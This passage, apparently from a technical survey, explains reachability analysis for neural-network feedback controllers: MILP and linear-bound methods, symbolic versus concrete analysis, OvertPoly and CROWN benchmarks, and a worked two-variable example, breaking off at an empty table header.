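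In the worst case, the solver can't rule out any combinations of switches early and has to try them all. With m switches per step, there are 2^m combinations for one step and 2^(mT) for T steps. Sidrane and Tumova give 2^(mT) as the approximate worst case even when the analysis solves a symbolic problem for every step up to T, because the longest problem accounts for most of the total. Concrete analysis solves T separate one-step problems, so its worst case is only about T · 2^m. With ten switches per step and ten steps, concrete analysis would try about 10,000 combinations and symbolic analysis about 10³⁰.

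Solvers usually need far fewer. Sidrane and colleagues found that the switches from the network slowed the solver much more than the switches from the line segments around the dynamics. They could therefore use enough segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%. The number of state variables mattered little on their benchmarks. A cruise-control problem with six variables and 55 steps took only 1.24 times as long as a pendulum problem with two variables and 25 steps.

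### Valid answers from an unfinished search

While a MILP solver searches for a maximum, it tracks the best value it has found so far and the dual bound, a value that no solution can exceed. The gap between the two narrows as the search goes on.

Suppose the solver runs out of time with a best value of 1.20 and a dual bound of 1.26. The true maximum lies between them, so a box that ended at 1.20 might leave out reachable states. A box that ends at 1.26 may be larger than necessary, but it is safe to use in a proof. The same reasoning applies to a minimum, where the dual bound lies below the true value.

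Sidrane and colleagues always build their boxes from the dual bounds. Even a completed search leaves a small gap between the dual bound and the best value found, because solvers work with finite precision. Dual bounds also allow a time limit for each problem. As a safeguard, the program gives the solver more time if it has no finite bound when time runs out or if the relative gap is above 50%, as Sidrane describes in *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*, a talk about the software.

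### Checking for unsafe states without computing a set

Safety can also be proved without computing the reachable set, by adding the unsafe condition to the constraints and checking whether they have a solution. For the pendulum at step 25, the extra constraint is θ(25) ≤ −0.2167. If the constraints have no solution, no trajectory is unsafe at that step. OVERT repeats this check for every step up to the horizon. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* applies the same idea, known as bounded model checking, with a different type of solver.

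A feasibility check avoids the error from the final box. Suppose the rotating system is unsafe if both variables exceed 1.2 after one step. The box around the reachable set extends to √2, or about 1.41, in each variable, so it overlaps the unsafe region and cannot prove safety. But the sum of the two variables after one step is √2 · x₁(0), which is at most 1.41, and an unsafe state would need a sum above 2.4. The feasibility problem therefore has no solution, which proves that the system is safe at that step.

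If a solution exists, the solver returns a complete trajectory. This trajectory may be spurious, because the program uses the line-segment bounds in place of the real dynamics. One can check it by simulating the real system from the same initial state.

Sidrane and colleagues compared both approaches on several benchmarks. One of these, TORA, is a cart attached to a wall by a spring and steadied by a rotating mass. It has four state variables, and the task is to prove that the first stays between −2 and 2 for 15 steps. The researchers also used dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, to run the feasibility checks on two problems, and gave it a 12-hour limit.

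| Problem | Hidden layers | Steps | Computing sets | Feasibility checks | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (S1) | 2 × 25 neurons | 25 | 99 s | 77 s | no result |
| TORA (T1) | 3 × 25 neurons | 15 | 232 s | 79 s | 12,655 s |
| TORA (T3) | 3 × 100 neurons | 15 | over 18 hours | under 9 minutes | not run |

On T3, the feasibility checks were more than 120 times faster than the set computation, although their programs were longer. Each check started from the initial set, so the last one covered all 15 steps, whereas the set computation restarted every five steps. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers of the T3 network make optimising over the state variables especially hard, but they did not test this.

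Part of the reason may be that the property is easy to prove. The first variable starts between 0.6 and 0.7, far from the limits of −2 and 2. The solver can rule out a violation by dropping each branch once a rough bound shows that the variable stays within the limits, whereas finding the exact maximum requires it to keep working on every branch that might still improve the answer. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when the reachable set comes close to the unsafe region. On the benchmarks other than TORA, the feasibility checks were consistently faster, but generally by less than a factor of ten.

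The two approaches proved the same properties in these experiments, so avoiding the final box only made the feasibility checks faster. Computed sets can be reused, whereas feasibility checks require a new round of solving for each new question. For a car that was supposed to reach a goal region, the boxes did not touch the goal at any step, which proved that the car never reaches it. Sidrane and colleagues recommend feasibility checks whenever the set itself is not needed.

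### OvertPoly and polyhedral enclosures

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande et al., 2025, revised 2026) presents OvertPoly, a faster successor to OVERT. The two differ mainly in how they handle functions of several variables, such as the car's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. OVERT splits this product into many one-variable functions, whereas OvertPoly bounds it as a single function.

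OvertPoly bounds the function with a polyhedral enclosure. It places a grid of points over the rectangle of possible speeds and headings and calculates a lower and an upper value for the function at each point. It then divides the rectangle into triangles with corners at the grid points. Over each triangle, the three lower values define a flat floor and the three upper values define a flat ceiling. The enclosure is the space between the floors and the ceilings, and it contains the graph of the function. With more than two variables, the same construction uses simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles.

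OvertPoly calculates the values at the grid points by combining OVERT's bounds for one-variable functions. For a sum, it adds the bounds. For a product, it uses interval arithmetic to multiply the ranges of the two factors over each grid cell. It then gives each grid point the loosest bounds from the surrounding cells. This is quick but treats the two factors as independent within a cell.

For the product of two variables, a set of four inequalities called the McCormick envelope is tighter. If x is at least p and y is at least q, then (x − p)(y − q) ≥ 0, which gives the lower bound

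xy ≥ py + qx − pq

The other three inequalities follow in the same way from the remaining combinations of lower and upper limits. On a five-step run of the car model, the McCormick envelope made the final set 56% smaller and increased the runtime from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

In the MILP, each point in the rectangle is a weighted average of grid points. One binary variable per triangle selects the triangle that contains the point, and only the corners of that triangle can have weights above zero. Averaging the lower and upper values at the grid points with the same weights gives the bounds on the function.

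OvertPoly also uses a dependency graph to keep the programs small. The graph records which state variables and control inputs each update needs, so when the solver optimises one variable, the program leaves out everything that cannot affect it. The cruise-control model has six state variables, but each update depends on only two or three of them. In one-step analyses, the graph cut the runtime from 186 to 12 seconds on this model and from 2.6 to 1.1 seconds on the pendulum. The savings may be smaller over several steps, because a variable can depend indirectly on more of the others as the steps accumulate.

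Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, which implements OVERT's method, and with CORA, which propagates curved sets called polynomial zonotopes. Times are in seconds, and the last column gives the volume of OvertPoly's final set divided by the volume of OVERTVerify's.

| Benchmark | Steps per MILP | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
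| Cruise control | 1 | 12.3 | 110.9 | 4.8 | 1.02 |
| TORA | 1 | 562 | 984 | not verified | 1.03 |
| Car | 10 | 3,941 | 16,348 | not verified | 1.59 |

Only the car benchmark tests symbolic analysis, with five blocks of ten steps each. OvertPoly was about four times faster there than the other tool, but its final set was 59% larger. The containment proof does not apply to this comparison because the two tools use different bounds.

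A test on a model of an aircraft's orientation, with six state variables and many products, shows the same trade-off more sharply. Akinwande and colleagues increased the number of steps per program from 1 to 20 and added up the runtimes. OVERTVerify's total passed three hours by three steps, while OvertPoly's was still below three hours at 20. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller. A long symbolic horizon preserves the dependence between steps, but loose bounds within each step can still make the sets much larger. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses OvertPoly's method to compute its forward reachable sets.

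### What determines the solving time in practice

The experiments with OvertPoly also suggest that the number of binary variables is a poor guide to solving time. When Akinwande and colleagues used CROWN to calculate tighter values of lo and hi for the TORA network, the number of unstable ReLUs fell from 126 to 53, but the runtime fell by only 13%. The final set stayed the same because the ReLU encoding is exact with either set of bounds.

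They also tried a more compact encoding of the enclosures, which numbers the simplices in binary, so 1,000 simplices need only 10 binary variables. This encoding reduced the runtime from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on a 30-step version of the car benchmark. Adding 100 constraints that tighten the ReLU encoding reduced the TORA runtime to 305 seconds but slowed down the car benchmark.

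Retraining the network had a far larger effect. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with the same three layers of 100 neurons, and OvertPoly's runtime fell from 562 seconds to 2. Doubling the layers' width increased it only to 3 seconds. They suggest that the new networks are better conditioned. The size of a network does not reliably predict how long its MILP will take to solve.

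The MILP approach still has limits despite these results. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues write that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks and restrict the choice of activation functions. Their newer tool, CLIPPER, keeps the polyhedral enclosures but replaces the MILP solver with linear bounds that a graphics processor can compute for many branches in parallel.

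## Symbolic analysis by linear bounds on the unrolled system

Symbolic analysis takes less computation if, instead of solving an integer program, it replaces every nonlinear operation in the unrolled loop with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. It then combines these into bounds on the state at step t that are linear functions of the initial state. Everett and colleagues used CROWN in this way to bound the controller within one step. Symbolic analysis applies the same algorithm to the controller and the plant across all the steps together.

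CROWN was originally a method for ordinary layered networks. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended it to any computational graph, where nodes are elementary operations and edges pass results between them. They call this family of methods linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). An unrolled feedback loop is one such graph. Its inputs are the initial state x(0) and, if the system has disturbances, one disturbance w(s) for each step s.

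### One relaxation for each operation

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give relaxations for the common operations:

- A weighted sum is already linear, so it needs no relaxation.
- A ReLU whose input z lies between lo < 0 and hi > 0 satisfies λz ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ hi (z − lo)/(hi − lo), for any slope λ between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is exactly linear.
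- A sine lies between a chord and a tangent where the curve bends only one way, and between two tangents where it bends both ways.
- A product lies between two planes from the McCormick envelope, one below and one above.

For a ReLU, linear bounds are coarser than the exact MILP encoding. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, the bounds allow any output from 0 to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

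### Substituting backward to the initial state

To find an upper bound on one state variable at step t, the algorithm starts from the equation for that variable and works backward. It replaces each nonlinear term with its upper bound if the term's coefficient is positive and with its lower bound if the coefficient is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of quantities from earlier in the graph. The algorithm repeats this step until only x(0) and the disturbances remain. A second pass with the upper and lower bounds swapped gives the lower bound on the state variable.

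The algorithm adds up the contributions from every operation that uses a quantity before replacing that quantity. For example, the state x(s) feeds both the plant and the controller. If the plant contributes x(s) and the controller contributes −0.5x(s), the algorithm carries a coefficient of 0.5 back to the previous step. Opposing effects therefore cancel before the analysis computes a range, even if they reach the final state by different routes.

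In the notation of Rober and How, the result for a system without disturbances is:

Ψx(0) + α ≤ x(t) ≤ Φx(0) + β for every x(0) in X₀

Each row of the matrices Ψ and Φ belongs to one final state variable, and each column to one initial state variable. (Φ and Ψ had the opposite roles in the controller bounds of Everett and colleagues.) If X₀ is a box with centre p and half-lengths ε, the box at step t extends from

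Ψp + α − |Ψ|ε to Φp + β + |Φ|ε,

where the bars again replace every entry with its absolute value. As in one-step analysis, this needs no solver. For a linear closed loop x′ = Mx, both matrices equal Mᵗ, so the half-widths are |Mᵗ|ε, those of the smallest possible box.

Disturbances add one matrix of coefficients for each step. A gust that affects two state variables remains a single quantity in these bounds. If it raises both by the same amount and a later state depends on their difference, its effect cancels. A box around the intermediate state bounds each variable separately, so it would lose the fact that the two change together.

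The bounds hold because, on any real trajectory, each operation's input lies in the range where its relaxation is valid, so every replacement is a true inequality. The substitution can also start from any weighted sum of the final state variables, such as the one that defines a face of the unsafe set. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* describes a related approach that adds the safety condition to the graph as extra layers after the dynamics.

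### What the coefficients keep and the relaxations lose

The 45° rotation shows both effects. Its plant computes x₁′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and its network computes x₂′ = u = z, where z = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The network builds z from two ReLUs, as max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0). x₁ and x₂ both start between −1 and 1, so z lies between −√2 and √2 at the first step.

After two steps, x₁(2) = (x₁(1) − u(0))/√2, so an upper bound on x₁(2) requires a lower bound on u(0). With a slope of 0.5 for the lower bound on max(z, 0), the relaxations give u(0) ≥ z − 0.71. Substituting this and the equation for x₁(1) gives:

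x₁(2) ≤ −x₂(0) + 0.5

The true value is −x₂(0), so the coefficients keep the whole relationship between the initial and final states, and the relaxations add a constant error of 0.5. The true maximum is 1. This bound gives a maximum of 1.5, and concrete analysis with exact one-step bounds gives 2.

The extra 0.5 arises because the algorithm relaxes the two ReLUs separately. At z = 0, both output 0, but the relaxation allows the second to output 0.71 while the first outputs 0. In general, a linear bound keeps a straight-line trend between an operation's input and output but loses the output's exact position around that trend. This loss can also affect the coefficients. With a slope of 0 instead of 0.5, the bound would be 0.25x₁(0) − 0.75x₂(0) + 0.5, which has the same maximum but the wrong dependence on the initial state.

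### The theorem comparing one-shot and recursive analysis

Chen and colleagues proved that one-shot (symbolic) analysis never gives a larger set than recursive (concrete) analysis if the bounding method is separable. A separable method gives the same answer as an optimisation problem of the following form:

minimise J(final state), subject to (inputs of node k, output of node k) ∈ Sₖ for every node k

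The inputs of the graph must also lie in their given sets. Each set Sₖ describes one operation, exactly or approximately, and may use auxiliary variables, such as the 0-or-1 switch of a ReLU. The method is separable if no two operations share auxiliary variables. Both analyses must also use the same fixed directions for the faces of their sets, which for a box are the axis directions.

The previous section proved this containment for boxes and MILPs by induction over time steps. The proof by Chen and colleagues covers any polytope with fixed face directions and also explains the extra error of recursive analysis. Recursive analysis solves one problem to place each face of the intermediate set, then allows the intermediate state to be anywhere inside those faces. Chen and colleagues rewrite this procedure as one large problem that contains a separate copy of the first stage for each face.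 The extra error arises because different copies can follow different trajectories. In the rotation, for example, the limit x₁(1) ≤ √2 can come from one copy and the limit x₂(1) ≥ −√2 from another.

The one-shot problem has only one trajectory. Any solution to it is also a solution to the large problem, because every copy can follow that same trajectory. Recursive analysis therefore minimises over at least as many possibilities, so its minimum cannot be higher than the one-shot minimum. The same argument applies to every face of the final set.

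The gap between the two methods is thus the error from enclosing the intermediate states with a finite number of flat faces, which Chen and colleagues call the concretisation error. They tested this on a network that imitates a two-variable oscillator. When they used eight faces instead of a box's four, the recursive sets came closer to the one-shot sets. But each additional face requires another optimisation, and useful directions are hard to find when there are many state variables.

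The theorem covers MILP and linear-programming methods. It also covers backward linear bound propagation, because backward substitution gives the exact solution to a linear program built from the same linear bounds.

### Why forward propagation can reverse the result

Linear bounds can also be computed by forward propagation through the graph, which bounds each operation's output in terms of the initial state and passes those bounds to the next operation. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable optimisation problem that corresponds to this method. On their oscillator, forward propagation's one-shot box after two steps was looser than its recursive box.

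For example, suppose x(0) lies between −1 and 1, and the first step gives the bounds 0.5x(0) − 1 ≤ x(1) ≤ 0.5x(0) + 1. The second step copies x(1) into two units, p and q, and returns p − 0.5q, which equals 0.5x(1).

Forward propagation combines the upper bound on p with the lower bound on q, as if the two could differ, and gets a maximum of 1.75. Recursive analysis encloses x(1) between −1.5 and 1.5, then treats it as a new exact input. Both p and q equal that input, so the maximum is 0.75. Backward propagation also gets 0.75 in a one-shot analysis, because it adds the coefficients 1 and −0.5 before using the bounds on x(1).

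Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. Plain intervals bound its output between −56 and 32, forward propagation between −56 and 24.3, and backward propagation between −42 and 24.3. The exact range is −33 to 18.9. One neuron in the first layer affects the lower bound through two paths, with coefficients of −3.5 and 2, and only backward propagation combines them into −1.5. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) likewise attributes the error of forward propagation to relaxations that ignore later layers, and describes the extra computation for backward propagation as moderate.

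### The cart-pole experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their theorem on a cart with a pole hinged to it. The cart weighs 0.25 kg, and the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is 0.4 m long. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

In the first experiment, a single ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons imitated the whole closed loop, including a conventional predictive controller. Each time step was 0.05 seconds. The initial set spanned 0.2 in the position and in each velocity, and 0.07 radians in the angle. Chen and colleagues computed the boxes by linear programming with both lower bounds on each ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, which together are tighter than a single sloping bound.

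The recursive boxes quickly became too loose to be useful and were plotted for only eight steps, whereas the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. However, the solver took 52 times as long in one-shot mode for the first eight steps (161.3 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds in recursive mode).

The second experiment used backward linear bounds. The model combined linear dynamics with a small tanh network for the remaining nonlinear effects. It had a ReLU controller with 100 hidden neurons and a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each state variable. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, and the runtimes were much closer, at 2.22 and 1.01 seconds. But the comparison covered only three steps, or 0.15 seconds of motion, because both methods' bounds became too loose after that.

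The two experiments used different models and initial sets, so they do not measure how much looser linear bounds are than linear programming. They do show that analyzing the steps together is not enough to keep the bounds tight over long horizons if the relaxations are weak. The boxes apply only to the learned models, not to the physical equations that the networks imitate.

### When the guarantee can fail

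The theorem assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each operation. Tools that choose relaxations automatically can violate this assumption. Xu and colleagues describe a common rule for the lower bound on a ReLU, which sets the slope λ to 1 if hi > |lo| and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose a state variable at step 2 is the output of a ReLU. Concrete analysis puts the ReLU's input between −1 and 0.9, so the rule sets the slope of the lower bound to 0, and the output is bounded below by 0. Symbolic analysis finds a tighter input range, −0.8 to 0.9. This tighter range makes the rule set the slope to 1, which lowers the bound to −0.8, so the symbolic set extends beyond the concrete one.

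The ranges used to compute the linear bounds can also come from a method that overestimates them. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, uses a concrete pass to compute the boxes over which the symbolic analysis relaxes the plant, and interval analysis to compute the input ranges inside the controller. If a ReLU's input range is −w to w, its linear upper bound at z = 0 is w/2, while its true value is 0, so a box 32 times too wide can make this error 32 times larger.

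The theorem still holds with loose ranges if the concrete analysis uses the same relaxations. But a concrete pass can be more precise than the linear bounds computed after it, for instance if it solves an exact MILP at each step. A symbolic analysis that relaxes the same operations over the whole box can then return a larger set than the concrete pass does.

Intersecting the symbolic box with the concrete one guards against both problems. The intersection contains every reachable state and is never larger than either box. In the ReLU example, it restores the lower bound of 0. If the concrete boxes are already available, the intersection takes almost no extra computation. An analysis that intersects the boxes at each step can also compute the next step's relaxations over the intersection, which stops some of the excess from spreading.

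### Choosing the slopes by optimisation

The best slope for a unit's linear lower bound depends on how later operations use the unit's output, so it can differ between the faces of the same box. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and y = max(z, 0). For a lower bound on y alone, the best slope is 0, which gives the exact minimum, 0. For a lower bound on y − 0.5z, slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.5, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0.

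*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. Its method, alpha-CROWN, calculates how the final bound changes with each slope and moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, keeping them between 0 and 1. Any slopes in that range give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

For fixed input ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each ReLU. In the rotation example, no choice of slopes can reduce the bound of 1.5 on x₁(2), because the linear program also gives 1.5. Because of this equivalence, the theorem also applies when both analyses use optimal slopes and the same input ranges. It gives no guarantee if the search for slopes stops before reaching the optimum.

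Optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than that linear program when the ReLUs' input ranges are not fixed. Slopes in early layers affect the computed input ranges of later ReLUs, and *Fast and Complete* optimises these ranges together with the final bound. In an unrolled loop, a better slope at step 1 can therefore tighten the relaxations at step 5.

The same idea works for the plant. CLIPPER starts from the lower and upper values that a polyhedral enclosure assigns to its grid points. It takes a plane of any slope and shifts it down until it lies on or below all the lower values, which gives a valid lower bound. For the upper bound, it shifts a plane up until it lies on or above all the upper values. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting each product in the car model into simpler functions and relaxing them separately. With 50 rounds of slope optimisation and no splitting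 of sets, the single planes took 12.4 seconds and the separate relaxations took about 88, but the single planes gave a set at step 15 with 3.3 times the volume.

### Cost

Linear bounds avoid the search over combinations of switches that can make a MILP exponentially slow. Li and colleagues compare the runtimes of one backward pass and the gradient calculation used to train a network. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do for many bounds in parallel. General linear-programming solvers are much harder to parallelize on this hardware.

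The cost still grows with the horizon. A backward pass from step t goes through t copies of the loop. Its cost depends on how the analysis obtains the input ranges for the relaxations. If they come from a concrete pass, only the state variables need long backward passes. The tightest standard approach instead runs a separate backward calculation for the input of every nonlinear operation. With m such operations per step and a cost of r for taking one of them back through one step, the total for T steps is about

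m · r · (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ m · r · T²/2.

Concrete analysis goes back through only one step at a time, so its total computation is about m · r · T. At 30 steps, symbolic analysis therefore takes about 15 times as much computation. Slope optimisation multiplies the symbolic computation by the number of optimisation rounds.

Exact methods can become too slow at much shorter horizons. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) used an exact solver instead of linear bounds to verify controllers that choose from a few discrete actions. For a car that must climb a hill, a one-shot check took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps, although the network had only one hidden neuron. For the cart-pole controllers, no one-shot check beyond ten steps finished within that time. Recursive analysis in short blocks, mostly of a single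 step, handled horizons of 200 steps for the car and 25 for the cart-pole, but produced looser sets.

Memory can also limit analysis with linear bounds, because the algorithm stores a row of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, and processing many rows in parallel means holding them all in memory at once. In Rober and How's experiments, purely symbolic analysis of a ground robot over 52 steps ran out of memory.

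## A two-variable example worked by each method

A system with two state variables and a single ReLU is small enough to work through by hand with each method:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = x₂ − max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

In this example, x₁ is the position of a mass on a line and x₂ is its velocity, in distance per time step. The controller is a one-neuron network that computes the next position, x₁ + x₂, and, if this is positive, lowers the velocity by the same amount. The mass starts with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. The question is whether x₁ can exceed 0.5 after two steps.

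Let x₁ and x₂ without a step number be the initial values, and let s = x₁ + x₂ and r = max(s, 0). Then:

x₁(1) = s and x₂(1) = x₂ − r

x₁(2) = s + x₂ − r

Since r is never less than s, x₁(2) is never more than x₂, which is at most 0. The answer is therefore no, with a margin of 0.5. The lowest value is −2, which the mass reaches from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, so the exact range of x₁(2) is [−2, 0]. To prove the property, a method must compute an upper bound on x₁(2) of at most 0.5.

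### Concrete analysis

After one step, x₁(1) = s ranges from −1 to 1. The new velocity equals x₂ if s is negative and −x₁ if s is positive, so it ranges from −1 to 0. The box is therefore [−1, 1] × [−1, 0]. The system reaches all four limits, so no smaller box is valid.

The second step adds the two intervals. It gives x₁(2) a range of [−2, 1], and the proof fails.

The upper limit of 1 comes from the box's corner (1, 0), which the system cannot reach. The position can be 1 after one step only if the mass starts at rest at x₁ = 1. In that case, the controller lowers the velocity to −1, so the state is (1, −1). The velocity can be 0 after one step only if the mass starts at rest at x₁ = 0, which leads to the state (0, 0). The corner combines the position from one trajectory with the velocity from the other. Chen and colleagues isolate this error in their proof, where each face of the intermediate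 set can come from a different trajectory.

The states reachable after one step form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), which fills half of the box. The sum of position and velocity is at most 0 throughout the triangle. The states in the box that would lead to a violation are those with a sum above 0.5. They occupy one-sixteenth of the box's area, at the corner (1, 0).

The one-step bounds are already exact, so they cannot be improved, but looser ones would give a wider range. If the analysis bounds the network and the plant separately, as in the methods that Everett and colleagues improved on, it pairs any r between 0 and 1 with any x₂ between −1 and 0. The velocity after one step then ranges from −2 to 0, and x₁(2) from −3 to 1. The lower limit on x₁(2) is looser than with the exact bounds, but the upper limit is still 1.

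### The mixed-integer program

The ReLU's input s lies between −1 and 1. With a switch d, the exact encoding of the two steps is:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 and s = x₁ + x₂
- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ s
- r ≤ d and r ≤ s + 1 − d
- d is 0 or 1

The solver minimises and maximises s + x₂ − r. If d = 1, then r = s, so the expression reduces to x₂, which lies between −1 and 0. If d = 0, then r = 0 and s is at most 0, so the expression becomes s + x₂, which lies between −2 and 0. The MILP therefore gives the exact overall range, [−2, 0], which proves the property.

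The solver can find both the maximum and the minimum from the first linear program, without trying both values of d. Tjeng and colleagues point out that letting the switch take any value between 0 and 1 turns their encoding into a known linear relaxation of the ReLU. Here, the last two limits on r combine into r ≤ (s + 1)/2. The constraint r ≥ s still gives a maximum of 0, and the new limit gives a minimum of −2.

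Relaxing the switch d loosens the lower bound on the velocity after one step, x₂ − r. The relaxed minimum is −1.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the ReLU's input is 0 but the relaxation allows an output of 0.5. The solver has to branch on d to find the true minimum, −1.

A feasibility check is even shorter. It adds the constraint s + x₂ − r ≥ 0.5, which contradicts r ≥ s and x₂ ≤ 0.

### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

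Linear bound propagation keeps only one lower bound on the ReLU, r ≥ a·s, for some slope a between 0 and 1. Substituting it into the expression for x₁(2) gives:

x₁(2) ≤ (1 − a) x₁ + (2 − a) x₂

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 1 − a. A slope of 0 therefore gives an upper limit of 1, the same as concrete analysis, while a slope of 1 gives the exact limit, 0. Any slope of at least 0.5 is enough for the proof. The lower limit is −2 for every slope, because it uses the upper bound on the ReLU instead.

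The exact value of x₁(2) is the smaller of x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. A slope of 1 gives the upper bound x₂, a slope of 0 gives x₁ + 2x₂, and a slope in between gives a weighted average of the two. The linear program above gives a tighter bound than a poorly chosen slope because it keeps both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ s, so it uses both expressions as upper bounds.

With a slope of 0, symbolic analysis fails for a different reason than concrete analysis. The supposed violation follows a single trajectory from (1, 0), but along it the ReLU outputs 0 for an input of 1. Simulating the real system from the same start gives (1, −1) and then (0, −1), so the violation is spurious. In the concrete analysis, every ReLU output is correct, but between steps the trajectory jumps to a corner it never reached.

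At a slope of 0, symbolic analysis matches concrete analysis. This is consistent with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which guarantees only that the symbolic set is no larger than the concrete set.

Tools often use the rule from the previous section, which sets the lower bound's slope to 1 or 0 depending on which limit of the ReLU's input is farther from zero. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN and uses this rule because it minimises the area between the ReLU and its lower bound. The older Fast-Lin method gives the lower bound the same slope as the upper bound.

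For an input between −1 and 1, the area is 0.5 for every slope, so the criterion does not favour any of them. The outcome depends on how the rule breaks the tie:

- Zhang and colleagues use a slope of 1 in a tie, and the upper limit on x₁(2) is 0.
- Fast-Lin uses a slope of 0.5, and the limit is 0.5, which is just enough for the proof.
- The version of the rule in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* picks a slope of 1 only if the upper limit is strictly farther from zero. It therefore uses a slope of 0 here, and the limit is 1.

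A small change to the initial set can also loosen the first of these results. Suppose the mass starts with x₁ between 0 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. The ReLU's input then lies between −1 and 0.9, and the area criterion now gives a slope of 0. The upper limit on x₁(2) rises from 0 to 0.9, although the initial set is smaller. Concrete analysis also gives 0.9, so intersecting the two boxes does not lower this limit.

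The choice of slope usually matters less than this. On two large image classifiers, the input changes that could be proved harmless were 19 to 26% larger with Zhang and colleagues' rule than with Fast-Lin, but the calculation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

Optimising the slope removes the dependence on the rule. The limit is 1 − a, so it falls as the slope a increases. The gradient method of Xu and colleagues therefore raises the slope to 1 from any starting value. With the smaller initial set, the limit is 0.9(1 − a), and the method again ends at a slope of 1 and a limit of 0.

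### A ReLU that only looks unstable

At the second step, the controller's ReLU receives x₁(1) + x₂(1). This sum is never positive, so the ReLU always outputs 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such a ReLU stably inactive, and it needs neither a switch nor a relaxation.

Taking the input ranges for a symbolic analysis from a concrete pass makes the ReLU appear unstable, because the box after one step, [−1, 1] × [−1, 0], gives it an input range of [−2, 1]. This does not affect x₁(2), which does not depend on the second control input, but it does affect x₂(2) and every later state.

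In a MILP, the mistake adds a second binary variable. The solver may have to consider four combinations instead of two, but its answer is still exact. With linear bounds, the mistake makes the answer looser. For an input z between −2 and 1, the upper bound on the ReLU is (z + 2)/3, which allows an output of 0.67 at z = 0. Carrying this bound back to the initial state gives a lower limit of −1.67 for the velocity after two steps. The limit would be −1.5 if the analysis treated the ReLU as inactive, and the true minimum is −1.

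Concrete analysis, by contrast, computes this limit exactly. Its box after two steps is [−2, 1] × [−1, 0], while linear bounds with a slope of 1 for the first ReLU give [−2, 0] × [−1.67, 0]. Neither box contains the other, and their intersection, [−2, 0] × [−1, 0], is the smallest box that contains every state reachable after two steps.

In this system, the input to the second ReLU is x₁(2). An analysis that has already computed the symbolic range of x₁(2), [−2, 0], can reuse it to determine that the ReLU is inactive.

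### The third step

Concrete analysis continues from the box [−2, 1] × [−1, 0] and gives x₁(3) a range of [−3, 1], whereas the exact range is [−3, 0]. The upper limit stays at 1 at every later step, even though the unreachable state (1, 0) would move to (1, −1) and then to (0, −1). This happens because each box also contains (0, 0), which does not move. The next box combines position 1 from (1, −1) with velocity 0 from (0, 0), so it contains (1, 0) again.

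A MILP that covers all three steps gives the exact range of x₁(3). In this example, OVERT's hybrid-symbolic method, from Sidrane and colleagues, finds the same range with less computation. It uses the box from a symbolic query both as the starting set for the following steps and as the domain for the next bounds. The symbolic box after two steps is [−2, 0] × [−1, 0], and one concrete step from it gives the exact range, [−3, 0].

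The restart loses some dependence. The reachable set after two steps is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−2, −1), which again fills only half of its box. But over the box, the sum x₁ + x₂ is largest at (0, 0) and smallest at (−2, −1), and the system can reach both points, so including the unreachable corner (−2, 0) does not loosen the bounds on the sum.

Further concrete steps are also exact. The ReLU is inactive throughout the box, so the system reduces to x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂′ = x₂. Increasing either variable at one step now never decreases either variable at the next, which is the condition under which concrete boxes do not grow through wrapping. After t steps, the range of x₁ is [−t, 0]. A single two-step symbolic query is therefore enough to prove that x₁ stays at or below 0.5 at every step from step 2 onwards.

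Most systems need repeated queries. For the pendulum controllers that Sidrane and colleagues tested, one-step boxes were too loose to prove the limit on the angle, but the proof succeeded with symbolic queries at steps 10, 20 and 25.

The table gives the range of x₁ for each method. For the linear bounds, the slope refers to the first ReLU. The concrete pass gives the second ReLU an input range of [−2, 1], and the area criterion sets its slope to 0.

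| Method | x₁ after two steps | x₁ after three steps | Proves x₁(2) ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
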